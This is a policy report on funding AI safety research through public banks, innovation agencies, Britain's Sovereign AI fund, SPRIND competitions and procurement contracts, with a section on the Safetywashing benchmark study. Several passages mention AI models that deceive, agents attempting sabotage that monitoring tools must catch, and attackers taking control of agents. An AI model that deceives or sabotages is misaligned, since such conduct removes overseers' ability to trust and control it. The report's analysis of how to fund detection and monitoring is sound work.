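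KfW's building programmes show how a bank can carry out a mission. KfW offers cheaper loans to owners who meet high energy standards, and an engineer can check whether a building meets them. The owner also saves on heating, which helps to repay the loan. Alignment research has no comparable standard and produces no savings for the borrower. Evaluation fits this model better, but it depends on customers who want or need tests. A law that required testing would probably create that market faster than cheap loans to the testers.

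Critics say state banks crowd out private investors and are bad at picking winners. Mazzucato and Penna argue that both criticisms look different when the aim is to create a market. In alignment theory, crowding out is a minor worry, but picking winners is a serious problem.

Bankers learn to judge borrowers by seeing who repays. A bank that judged research groups this way would learn the wrong lessons, because repayment is a poor measure of research quality. A laboratory might repay its loan from consulting fees after producing nothing useful, while a group that made an important discovery might default because it gave the result away.

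A bank can reduce this problem by letting outside scientists choose the projects. The EIB already adds six non-voting experts to its board, though its statute doesn't require any of them to be scientists. Expert reviewers have their own weaknesses, especially in a small field where they know many of the applicants, but they can at least tell whether a proof is likely to work. A bank would still need a government to cover the cost, because the proof wouldn't earn money.

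Innovation agencies avoid much of this difficulty. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and Germany's SPRIND exist to support risky technology and don't need every project to earn a return. Government AI institutes also have staff who already test advanced models. Their main weakness is a lack of money. The British institute's early budget was tiny compared with what KfW borrows in a year. Omarova also points out that American agencies depend on unpredictable budget votes in Congress and can only fund subjects within their remit. A government can partly solve this by committing several years of funding at the start.

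### Proposals for new institutions

Some researchers and think tanks would rather build new institutions than adapt old ones. In 2023, two years before he founded LawZero, Bengio proposed a network of publicly funded non-profit laboratories that companies would not control. With several laboratories, the work could continue if one team failed or one government withdrew. If several countries shared control, any one of them would also find it harder to keep the results for itself. The cost would depend on whether the laboratories trained large models of their own. If each received the C$300 million that LawZero may get, a network of five would cost C$1.5 billion.

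A "CERN for AI" would put more of the work in one place. The name refers to the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where countries share equipment that few would buy alone. CERN's member states contribute according to the size of their economies, and each has a vote on its council. An AI laboratory could use the same arrangement. The cost would depend on the laboratory's scope, since people use the name for everything from a safety institute to a full competitor to the frontier developers. If it cost £1 billion a year and 20 countries split that equally, each would pay £50 million.

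Physicists from rival countries can share their discoveries at CERN because nobody is likely to sell a discovery about particles, but an AI laboratory modelled on CERN might produce a system that every member wants to exploit. The members would need to agree on who could use the results before they built anything, and a treaty on that could take years.

The Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, proposed a national version called Sentinel in 2023. The British government would fund the laboratory, and other countries could join later. Sentinel would study and test advanced models and advise regulators on its findings. Companies would give it access to their models voluntarily at first, and perhaps by law later. A technical expert would lead it, with freedom in hiring and spending similar to ARIA's.

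The institute gave Google DeepMind's former budget of about £1 billion a year as a guide to the cost, and argued that a laboratory too small to matter internationally would be worse than none. This is reasonable for a laboratory that must keep up with frontier developers, but a small group of theorists can do valuable work on far less. The institute that the British government set up later in 2023 took on much of the testing role with a much smaller budget.

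The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) called for a larger American effort under the Department of Energy or the national standards agency, NIST. Federal officials would oversee a joint project in which the leading AI companies would have to take part. The government would use "several billion dollars" to train models more powerful than companies could justify commercially. Researchers would study them in isolated data centres to discover dangerous behaviour early.

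This would be a risky use of a safety budget. The proposal relies on isolation to contain any dangerously capable system the project might create by accident. Its cost estimate is also out of date, because it used an upper estimate of $200 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Getting years ahead of companies would cost far more in 2026.

*Independent AGI Safety Companies* takes the opposite approach and would bar the companies it proposes from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Governments would fund these companies to develop safety tools, test other companies' systems and certify them before release. International bodies such as the United Nations or NATO could share the cost. Each company would have a charter protecting it from politicians, like those of central banks, and would report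 to a board of scientists, ethicists and representatives of civil society. The proposal gives no budget and says only that the work would cost a fraction of what developers spend on AGI.

The ban on building AGI would remove one conflict of interest, but combining research and certification would create another. A safety company that designed a monitoring tool and then certified systems that used it would be judging its own work. The proposal would also let these companies block unsafe systems, a regulatory power that would require legislation. Governments could instead have one body fund research and another decide which systems may be released.

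New institutions make the most sense for work that needs expensive shared equipment or legal access to companies' models. For ordinary research grants, a government can start sooner by giving money and a clear remit to an agency that already has scientific staff. It could use a development bank to finance the computing equipment and an institution like the IFC to finance evaluation companies abroad.

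| Institution | May it fund work that earns nothing? | Can it judge the science? | How fast can it act? | Who can give it orders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's oil fund | No, but parliament can spend its expected return | Not its job | Quickly within its mandate; major changes need parliament | Finance ministry, within parliament's rules |
| Temasek | Only through its charitable programmes | Would need to hire specialists | Quickly, because it controls its own portfolio | Its board; the president approves board members |
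| KfW | Yes, if the government assigns the task and someone covers the cost | Would need outside reviewers | Quickly for familiar loans | Supervisory board, chaired by a federal minister |
| European Investment Bank | Only if a government or another source repays the loan | Would need outside reviewers | Up to two months for opinions, then internal review | Member states jointly; the host country can block a project |
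| International Finance Corporation | No; it needs good prospects of profit | Would need outside reviewers | After a project review, sometimes with a feasibility study | Its board; the host country can block a project |
| Innovation agency or government AI institute | Yes | Best placed of the existing bodies | Quickly once it has a budget | Ministers and parliament, mainly through the budget |
| International laboratory, such as a "CERN for AI" | Yes | Yes, if it can recruit | Slowly, because members must first agree a treaty | Member states jointly |
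| National laboratory, such as Sentinel | Yes | Yes, if it can recruit | Faster than a treaty body, but may need legislation | National government, within limits set by law |
| Government-funded safety company | Yes | Yes, if it can recruit | Needs a charter, and legislation for powers to block systems | An oversight board, under its charter |

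## Writing the mandate

After choosing an institution, a government has to tell it what to fund. An instruction to "support safe AI" would leave almost everything to the institution's managers, who could use it to justify a grant for alignment theory, a loan to a chip company or funding for a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes. A useful mandate states the institution's purpose, what work it may and may not finance, what return it has to earn, which aims take priority when they conflict, and who can change the mandate.

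### A model text

A legislature could cover all of this in about 100 words:

> 1. The Fund shall pay for research and development to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm.
> 2. Work is eligible if it addresses a stated risk, is likely to reduce or reveal that risk at a given level of AI capability, and would not happen without the Fund.
> 3. The Fund shall not pay to make AI systems more capable, except as far as a safety experiment requires.
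> 4. The Fund need not recover its money.
> 5. This purpose prevails where it conflicts with economic growth or national advantage.
> 6. Only Parliament may change this mandate, by public vote, after publishing independent scientific advice.

The purpose clause refers to serious harm because looser terms such as "trustworthy AI" would cover nearly any improvement to a product. The government should add a short list of the harms it has in mind, such as loss of control of an AI system or help with building weapons.

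The eligibility clause requires applicants to name a risk, which gives reviewers something to check. The word "reveal" makes evaluation and interpretability research eligible, since both can find a danger without removing it. The phrase "at a given level of AI capability" excludes research that makes a system safer only by making it more capable. The last condition is additionality, which means that the work would not happen without public funding.

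Some safety experiments need a capable model, because a weak one may be unable to deceive anyone. The exclusion clause therefore allows the fund to pay for some capability, but no more than the experiment needs. If researchers can test a monitoring method on a model that costs £2 million to train, the fund shouldn't pay for one that costs £50 million.

Without the clause on returns, a finance ministry would probably apply its usual investment rules. Suppose a £100 million fund has to preserve its capital and spends £20 million on theoretical research that earns nothing. The other £80 million must then grow by 25 percent, and the managers will look for commercial projects that can achieve this.

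The priority clause settles choices such as whether to fund a foreign team or a domestic one. If reviewers score the foreign proposal at 90 for safety and the domestic one at 70, the fund picks the foreign team, even if the domestic team would create more local jobs. If the scores are 81 and 80, reviewers can't reliably tell the proposals apart, and the fund could choose the one that would create more local jobs. Without an order of priority, the managers could defend either choice in both cases, and nobody could show that they had departed from the mandate.

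The amendment clause prevents a minister from changing the fund's purpose by issuing new instructions, as ministers have done with safety institutes. But legislatures move more slowly than AI research, so the mandate should leave details that will soon be outdated, such as particular benchmarks, to guidance that the fund's scientists publish and update.

### Safety scores and general capability

"Safety" is hard to define in a funding rule because safety research often improves capability too. For example, reviewers could disagree at length about whether a method that helps a model understand its users is safety work.

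In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace such arguments with measurement. The title refers to presenting capability improvements as safety improvements. They examined whether the models that did well on safety benchmarks (standard tests of properties such as honesty) were simply the more capable ones.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering mathematics, medicine and common sense among other subjects. After putting the scores on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most:

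capability score of model i = w₁B_i1 + w₂B_i2 + … + w₁₂B_i12

Here B_ij is model i's score on benchmark j, and w_j is that benchmark's weight in the analysis. This single number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the chat models' scores.

Ren and colleagues then compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, the formula is

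correlation = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models come in the same order on both lists, except that the last two swap places, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9, or 90 percent. Zero means that the rankings are unrelated, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to be less safe. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 percent as low.

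| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Better answers about long texts, used in research on overseeing advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Better recognition of everyday moral rules | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Less repetition of common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers closer to what people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Less discrimination in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
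| Calibration error | Confidence that better matches accuracy | 20.1% |
| Human jailbreaks | More resistance to jailbreaks that people wrote | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Less repetition of the user's own opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Less knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. A developer could improve its TruthfulQA score by training a larger model, without doing any safety research. But more capable models were also more sycophantic and knew more about biological weapons.

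A small change in the measure can decide whether research looks like safety work. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Suppose one model gets 60 percent of answers right and always gives 60 percent confidence, while another gets 90 percent right and always gives 90 percent. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.24 and the second 0.09. The second scores better only because it is more accurate. In the study, safety as measured by the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with language models' accuracy, against 20.1 percent for a measure of calibration error alone.

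Advice on how to use a benchmark may not stop developers from reporting capability results as safety results. Scores on one part of BBQ, a test of social bias, have a 76.8 percent correlation with capability. BBQ's creators presented that part only as a check on the rest of the test, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result. Ren and colleagues also warn that researchers have an incentive to describe capability work as safety work in grant applications, which would include applications to a public fund.

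The figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, and Ren and colleagues recommended checking the correlations again as training methods change. Later work has followed their advice to design tests that separate safety from capability. In 2025 Ren and a larger group published *The MASK Benchmark*, which separates honesty from accuracy by testing whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise appears to believe. On this test, larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

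The 2024 study also concludes that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide for safety research. Its data can't support such a broad claim, because an idea can be right even if the benchmark for it is poor. The study left out fields without established benchmarks, such as research on making models' workings transparent. A fund that accepted only work with a measurable score would exclude much of the exploratory research that most needs public money.

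### An eligibility test

Reviewers can apply the model mandate by asking four questions about a proposal:

1. Which serious harm would the work help to prevent or detect, and how?
2. Would it still do so in a comparison between equally capable models?
3. Could any gain in capability add more risk than the work removes?
4. Would the work happen without the fund?

Where a good benchmark exists, reviewers can put a number on the second question:

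extra safety = change in safety score − (b × change in capability score)

Here b is the number of points the safety score usually rises when capability rises by one point. Reviewers can estimate b from earlier models, but the estimate is only a rough guide because the pattern in those models may not hold for a new method. For theoretical work, reviewers would have to judge the argument itself.

Consider a tool that examines a model's internal computations for signs of deception. Its developers could plant ten faults in a model and ask two groups of auditors, one with the tool and one without, to find them. If the first group finds seven and the second finds four, the tool helps at a fixed level of capability. It might also help companies improve their products, but probably not by much. The fund should then ask who would otherwise pay for the tool. Frontier developers already publish a good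 deal of interpretability research, so a grant to a university is more likely to add something than a grant to one of those companies. The tool is eligible if the grant is likely to support work that others wouldn't fund anyway.

A training method that makes a model both more obedient and more capable is a harder case. Suppose it raises the instruction-following score by 12 points and the capability score by 2, and that earlier models gained 5 points in instruction-following for every point in capability. The extra safety is 12 − (5 × 2) = 2 points, which may be within the margin of error. Obedience is also dangerous when the user is malicious. Since companies would pay for a method that improves their products, the fund should reject the proposal. It could still pay for a separate study of whether the method makes models refuse harmful requests more reliably.

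A safe-by-design model addresses a serious risk if it has no tendency to pursue its own goals. But nobody can compare it with an ordinary model until someone has built it, and building it means paying for capability. A company might also add the goals that its designers left out to the finished system. The fund could begin with small versions, test them against ordinary models of similar ability, and pay for a larger one only if the safety advantage lasts and scale is needed to learn more. Those stages are eligible for funding, but a full commercial product would go beyond what an experiment requires, so a government that wanted one should decide on it separately.

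### Growth, sovereignty and safety in one institution

Governments often want a fund to create jobs and reduce dependence on foreign technology as well as improve safety. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) uses an economic model to explain why the aim that is easiest to measure will tend to get the most effort. In one of its examples, teachers paid according to pupils' test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

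In a simple version of the model, a fund's managers divide their effort between growth (g) and safety (s). They receive a reward of p for each unit of growth and q for each unit of safety, and C is the cost to them of their total effort. They choose g and s to maximise

p × g + q × s − C(g + s)

Moving one unit of effort from safety to growth leaves the cost unchanged and changes the reward by p − q. If p is larger than q, the managers do best by putting no effort into safety, however much the public values it. If sovereignty is added as a third aim, the managers still do best by putting all their effort into whichever aim brings the largest reward.

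The reward for safety will usually be small because the results are hard to measure. A year without a catastrophe may reflect good research or luck. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people dislike risk, so a large reward for a result that depends mostly on luck is an expensive way to motivate them. Growth is much easier to measure. Britain's science department, DSIT, told Parliament that its key indicators include business research spending, investment flows and new companies from universities. The Cabinet Office similarly estimated in *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026) that a 5 percent share of a future trillion-dollar chip market would bring Britain $50 billion in revenue, but nobody can give a comparable figure for a theorem about oversight.

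Public managers rarely earn a bonus for each job they create. They are more likely to be rewarded with a larger budget, reappointment or a minister's praise, and many of them care about the work itself. Growth projects also become less attractive once a fund has backed the best ones. A real institution is therefore unlikely to abandon safety completely, but it would be under pressure to neglect it.

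Holmström and Milgrom's results suggest two remedies. A government can weaken the rewards for growth so that they don't crowd out safety, or it can make separate institutions responsible for promoting growth and funding safety work. A third option is to reserve a share of the budget for safety work. If managers still gain more from growth, they will be tempted to relabel commercial projects as safety work, so outside reviewers should decide which projects qualify.

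### Britain's Sovereign AI Fund

Britain launched Sovereign AI, a £500 million state venture fund for AI companies, in April 2026. The fund's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) describes its "single mission" as helping British founders start and expand their companies in Britain and succeed worldwide. The government's launch statement, DSIT's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, added jobs, growth and national security as aims. The fund's chairman, the venture capitalist James Wise, said it invests "on commercial terms". According to Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026), he also said each company must have the potential for huge commercial success.

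The fund usually invests £1 million to £10 million in exchange for shares. It can also give a start-up up to a million hours on AI chips in public supercomputers. The autumn Budget added £60 million for investments and £80 million for a separate procurement programme that covers some AI assurance. By December, Sovereign AI's *Backing British AI Startups* gave the fund's size as more than £600 million, a figure that presumably includes the procurement money.

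By early August the fund had bought shares in five companies and given six others only computing time. It announced at least three further investments in November. The table sorts these 14 companies by their main business.

| Category | Shares bought | Computing time only |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work | None | None |
| General industry | Callosum, Ineffable Intelligence, Isomorphic Labs, CuspAI, OLIX, Potential Sciences, Fractile | Five start-ups |
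| Defence and national security | Agon | One start-up |

The general companies work mainly on computing, new kinds of AI, and science. Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026) lists Callosum, which makes AI infrastructure; Ineffable Intelligence, which develops self-learning algorithms; and Isomorphic Labs, which designs medicines. Sovereign AI (2026) announced an investment in CuspAI, which uses AI to discover new materials. OLIX and Fractile design chips, and Potential Sciences simulates chemistry to help researchers design drugs. The six start-ups that received only computing time work on subjects such as biology and AI agents. One works on national security, according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s Sovereign AI supports supercomputing and drug discovery AI startups*.

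Agon comes closest to safety work. It is building a virtual battlefield where developers can train and test military AI, for instance to check that a system still works when an enemy disrupts its communications. In the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Agon would help make defence AI reliable and trustworthy. But Agon's chief executive described the aim as outperforming adversaries. Under the model mandate, a fund could pay for tests that reveal dangerous failures, but not for training more effective weapons.

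Outsiders can't calculate how much money went to each category because the amounts are secret, which the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* attributes to commercial sensitivity. The size of some funding rounds still raises doubts about additionality. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) reports that Fractile raised more than £500 million from all its investors. If the fund kept to its usual limit of £10 million, it supplied less than 2 percent of the total, and the company could probably have raised that share elsewhere.

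The government set the fund up to build successful British companies and strengthen national security. Its investments fit those aims, so the absence of safety companies is not mandate drift. Defence was part of the plan before Agon. EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* reported that the fund would work with the National Security Strategic Investment Fund to support defence companies. At the Budget, the Chancellor openly extended the fund's remit to robotics and other industrial AI, which was an ordinary policy decision.

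A stronger criticism is that the fund has neglected one of its own priorities, although eight investments are too few to prove it. The fund lists "Trust, Safety & Assurance" among six priority sectors, and the law firm Travers Smith described AI governance and security as a particular focus. Before the Budget the fund had five priority sectors. If it had picked one at random for each of eight investments, it would have had a 17 percent chance of missing any given sector. The requirement for huge commercial success makes a gap in trust and safety more likely, because an evaluation company may do useful work in a small market.

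The British government also funds AI security separately from Sovereign AI, much as Holmström and Milgrom's model implies it should. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology trade association techUK, reports more than £415 million for AI security in the autumn Budget, compared with £140 million for Sovereign AI. Much of the larger sum is for cyber defence and protection against biological threats, but £120 million goes to the AI Security Institute. If ministers wanted Sovereign AI to fund safety research as well, they would need to give it a separate budget for that work and exempt those projects from the commercial test, so it would be simpler to give the same money to the institute.

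## Matching the form of finance to the work

A public financing institution's choice between grants, loans, shares and contracts affects what researchers work on. Loans and shares have to bring the money back, so recipients need buyers for their work, which pushes them towards products that sell. Grants, computing time and research contracts can support work that has no commercial market, but they create other pressures.

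### Grants

When a grant pays for research that fails, the public bears the whole loss. The recipient has to do the promised work and report on it, but doesn't have to succeed. This makes grants the best fit for alignment theory and other exploratory research. A team that spends a £500,000 grant discovering that a promising oversight method doesn't work has saved other teams the effort and doesn't have to repay the money.

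Grant recipients have to please reviewers instead of customers, so they may propose work that looks certain to succeed, or exaggerate how relevant their work is to safety. A funder can reduce the first problem by judging renewals on the quality of earlier work, including work with negative results.

The terms of a grant can also exclude the cost of maintaining what it pays to build. Britain's Sovereign AI programme, for example, offers grants for assets that many companies can share, such as datasets, and AI assurance is one of the eligible fields. But the programme does not cover ongoing operating costs. A recipient could build a collection of models with planted faults for testing interpretability tools, then have no money to add newer models, and the collection would soon be out of date.

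### Staged competitions

A staged competition gives small sums to many teams, then larger sums to the teams that make the most progress. The public still bears the losses, but it can stop funding weak projects early. Germany's innovation agency SPRIND is running such a competition, the Next Frontier AI Challenge, with a budget of €125 million over 24 months. In July 2026, it announced the first ten teams, from five European countries (SPRIND, 2026).

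| Stage | Length | Maximum number of teams | Maximum per team | Maximum total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 months | 10 | €3 million | €30 million |
| 2 | 8 months | 6 | €8 million | €48 million |
| 3 | 9 months | 3 | €15.5 million | €46.5 million |

Each of the three winners can receive €26.5 million in all. Paying that much to all ten teams would cost €265 million, more than twice the budget. Under the staged plan, the seven losing teams receive at most €45 million between them.

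SPRIND takes no shares in return for the money, but the teams still have strong commercial incentives. SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI Challenge* (2026) lists four criteria for the jury: the approach, the work plan, the team and economic viability. By the end of the challenge, each winner should be ready to raise about €1 billion. The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition* points out that this money has to come from outside investors, not the challenge's budget.

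The rules on intellectual property also favour commercial use. Teams own their results, and SPRIND can request a non-exclusive right to use them for its own purposes. But teams must put the results to commercial use within a set period. If they don't, SPRIND's *FAQ* (2026) says the agency may demand ownership free of charge, or require the team to license the results to others on fair terms. The agency's slides for this challenge mention only the licences, and limit the power to require them to three years after the agreement ends. Before publishing a result, teams must also consider whether they can protect it legally.

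SPRIND designed the challenge to produce laboratories that can compete with American and Chinese companies. SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI* does not list safety among the challenge's aims. To qualify, a team needed an approach that promised at least a tenfold improvement in an area such as data efficiency, energy use or the ability to keep learning. Such improvements could make AI more capable without making it safer.

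A safety fund could use the same stages with different tests. In an interpretability competition, teams might first have to find planted deception in small models, then in larger models they had never seen. To reach the final stage, they would need an independent group to reproduce their results. The fund could also require winners to publish their methods instead of selling them.

The first stages needn't be expensive. SPRIND's *Funke Next Frontier AI Concepts* describes a smaller programme with up to €200,000 per team in the first stage, then up to €300,000 each for as many as five teams in the second. A safety fund that started ten teams on those terms would spend at most €3.5 million over both stages. The main drawback of competition is that it gives teams a reason to hide useful ideas from one another. Short stages also suit prototypes better than theory, because a mathematician may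 have little to show after seven months.

### Ordinary loans

A borrower has to repay an ordinary loan whether or not its research works. Suppose an evaluation company borrows £10 million at 5 percent interest and repays it in equal yearly instalments over ten years. It owes about £1.3 million a year. If each test of an AI system brings in £50,000 after costs, the company needs to sell 26 tests a year to cover the repayments. That gives it a reason to find more clients, but also to avoid upsetting a client whose system performs badly.

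The European Investment Bank's loans to the German company BioNTech show that lending can support risky research when there is a likely buyer. The bank agreed to lend €50 million for work on cancer treatments in December 2019 and up to €100 million more for a Covid-19 vaccine in June 2020. According to EIB (2020), the company would receive the second loan in two equal parts after reaching agreed milestones, and EU guarantees covered part of the risk.

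The vaccine project was expected to cost about €300 million, so the loan could cover a third. EIB's *Antiviral Vaccine RDI (COVID-19)* (2020) says the bank approved the loan in two months, when approval normally takes more than a year. BioNTech and its partners have since delivered 2 billion doses worldwide. The loan helped pay for research and manufacturing at a critical time, but the bank can't take credit for all of those doses because BioNTech also had other funding and a large partner in Pfizer.

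In July 2020 the bank also agreed to lend €75 million, in three equal parts, to another German vaccine company, CureVac, as Agence Europe's *EIB and CureVac conclude €75 million loan agreement* reported. CureVac's first Covid-19 vaccine was only about 48 percent effective in its main trial, and the company withdrew it in 2021. A lender to risky companies needs many borrowers, or a guarantee, to absorb such failures.

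Both companies were working on a product that governments badly wanted to buy and regulators already knew how to test. Alignment theorists have no such customers, so loans make more sense for an evaluation company with signed contracts, or for computing equipment that its owner can rent out or sell.

### Shares and convertible loans

A state that buys shares in companies can lose everything it paid for them, so it depends on a few large successes. Suppose a fund puts £5 million into each of ten companies. Eight fail and return nothing, and one returns only the £5 million. To break even, the fund needs £45 million from the tenth, nine times what it invested there. A fund with these odds will turn down an evaluation company that expects a steady but modest profit.

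Shares suit companies that could sell monitoring software or secure hardware to many customers. The most likely buyer for a successful safety start-up may be a frontier developer, which could keep the technology from its rivals. To prevent this, a public fund could insist on a right to block a sale, or on a permanent licence for other developers. Either condition would probably lower the share price, which the fund would have to accept as part of its safety mandate.

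A convertible loan starts as debt and usually turns into shares when the company next raises money. It is useful when a company is too young to value. For example, a fund might lend £1 million with the right to convert at a 20 percent discount. If new investors later pay £10 a share, the loan converts at £8 a share and the fund gets 125,000 shares, worth £1.25 million. If the company can't find new investors, the loan eventually falls due, often when there is little left to repay it. The fund ranks ahead of shareholders but may still lose nearly all its money.

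A company that takes a convertible loan has to impress the next investors, so it has much the same commercial incentives as one that sells shares. Such a loan could help a team turn a working interpretability tool into a product, but it would not suit a non-profit laboratory, which has no shares to offer.

### Public computing time

Computing time is a grant that researchers can spend only on computing. The state pays for the machines and bears the loss if an experiment fails. According to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*, Sovereign AI awards time on the university's supercomputer. The largest award is a million chip hours, which would be worth £2 million if a commercial provider charged £2 per chip hour.

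*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can use computing power to steer AI development. The owner of a machine can measure how much time people use and shut out those who break the rules, which is much harder with data or algorithms. A fund could therefore grant computing time in instalments and check how a team used each one before releasing the next. It would need to inspect the experiments, because a team could use the same number of hours to test a safety method or to train a better product.

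Computing time is valuable for evaluating large models, studying their internal workings and building safe-by-design prototypes. Public machines let researchers do this work without relying on computing credits from the companies whose models they study. But computing time is little help to a theorist who needs a salary, and it can encourage researchers to run larger experiments than they need. According to Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*, the programme judges applicants for computing time partly on their growth plans and whether they need a lot of computing. A safety fund would instead follow the model mandate and provide no more than the experiment needs.

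### The state as first customer

Under a research procurement contract, the state pays a company to develop something that a public body wants to use. The state bears most of the loss from a failure if it pays while the work is under way, but the company bears most of it if the state pays on delivery. Either way, the company has to build and test what the contract describes.

Britain's Sovereign AI programme can spend up to £180 million on such contracts. It launched the scheme in August 2026 with £100 million, and the rest appears to be the £80 million added in the autumn Budget. Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026) gives a range of £250,000 to £10 million per contract, with most between £1 million and £3 million. Only start-ups and other small or medium-sized companies can apply. They don't need a minimum turnover, they keep their intellectual property,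 and they may receive some money in advance if they would otherwise run short of cash.

One of the first four challenges concerns the safety of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Companies will work with the National Cyber Security Centre to develop ways for an organisation's head of security to judge the risks of a particular agent, or to reduce them through monitoring and other controls. The programme prefers solutions that many organisations could adopt, such as those built on open-source software.

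The government announced the first two contracts in December 2026, and neither was for the agent challenge. According to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, Arondite will receive £3.1 million to help the armed forces switch between AI models without replacing the systems underneath. Doubleword will receive £2 million over 18 months and aims to halve the cost of running AI models. The two contracts use less than 3 percent of the budget, so it is too early to say that the programme has neglected safety.

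Doubleword's contract has the advantage of a clear target. The published agent challenge calls for an "evidence-based approach" but sets no figure for how much safer an agent should become. A contract could set one. For example, if attackers took control of an unprotected agent in 20 of 100 hidden tests, the company would have to reduce that to five while blocking no more than 2 percent of the agent's legitimate tasks.

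Procurement suits evaluation and monitoring tools because public bodies need them and can try them in real work. It doesn't suit alignment theory. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* limits the scheme to technology that has moved beyond early research. A public customer may also have mixed motives. The agent challenge aims both to reduce risk and to speed up the use of agents. A department in a hurry may prefer a supplier who says the systems are ready, so someone outside the department should run the final tests.

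### Buying a result in advance

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a future product at an agreed price if it meets a set standard. The company developing it finances the research and bears the loss if the product fails. The British government is trying this with inference chips, which run AI models after training. In DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), it raised its commitment from £100 million to £150 million and planned to award the money that summer. According to *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*, the government would buy only chips that met set performance standards.

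The best-known precedent is a $1.5 billion commitment for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Five governments and the Gates Foundation funded the scheme, which began in 2009. Manufacturers agreed to supply poorer countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, the donors topped up the price to $7 for roughly the first fifth of the doses.

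Each manufacturer's share of the $1.5 billion equaled the share it promised to supply of a target of 200 million vaccine doses a year. In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, or 15 percent of the target, so each qualified for $225 million in top-up payments.

A 2020 review by the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported that three vaccines had been developed and more than 150 million children immunised, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. But GSK's and Pfizer's vaccines were already close to market when the scheme began, so it is better evidence that a commitment can increase production than that it can lead to a new invention. Some of those children might also have been vaccinated through ordinary aid.

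To buy a safety result in this way, a fund would have to describe it precisely before anyone had achieved it. This may be possible for a monitoring tool. Suppose a company's AI agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are attempts at sabotage. A tool that detects 90 percent of sabotage will catch nine of them. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless actions, it will produce about 10,000 false alarms a day, and the staff will soon ignore it. The fund's standard would therefore have to limit false alarms as well, perhaps to one per 100,000 harmless actions, or about ten a day.

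The fund should also keep the test cases secret and test tools on models released after it publishes the standard. Otherwise companies could design a tool that passes the test but fails on newer models. Paying per unit, as with vaccine doses, is difficult because software costs almost nothing to copy. The fund could instead pay for each year that a developer uses the tool, as long as independent testers confirm that it still works.

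It is much harder to specify in advance what result alignment theory should produce. Researchers don't yet know which theorem would make an advanced AI system safe. A fund could offer a prize for proving a particular theorem, and mathematicians could check the proof, but even a correct proof may rest on assumptions that real systems don't meet. An advance commitment would also make researchers concentrate on the chosen theorem even if a better idea appeared.

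### Matching developers' contributions

A fund could also let frontier developers help choose the research. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that governments make developers pay risk-based fees into a public insurance programme for AI disasters, with some of the revenue going to safety research. Developers would contribute to the projects they considered useful, and the government would add to each contribution through quadratic funding.

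This method, which Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl set out in 2019, gives more public money to projects with many supporters. If developers contribute c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, the project receives

total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

The government pays the difference between this total and the developers' own contributions. Suppose four developers each give £1 million to a project. In millions of pounds, the total is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = 16, so the government adds £12 million. If one developer gives £4 million alone, the total is (√4)² = 4 and the government adds nothing.

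When a developer pays for research, its rivals share the benefit, and the formula is meant to address this. In the example with four contributors, an extra £1 from any of them raises the project's funding by about £4. A developer will therefore keep contributing as long as it gains at least 25p from each additional pound of research. When that gain has fallen to 25p for all four, their combined gain from the last pound is £1, which equals its cost. This is the best amount of research for the developers as a group, but the calculation leaves out benefits to anyone else.

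Trout acknowledges that collusion and fraud could undermine the scheme. A developer with a favourite project could secretly give three rivals £1 million each to contribute, and put in £1 million itself. It would still spend £4 million, but the project would now receive £12 million of public money. Developers could also agree to support one another's projects without any secret payments. If a company split its £4 million among 16 fake contributors, each giving £250,000, the project would receive £64 million, £60 million of it from the government.

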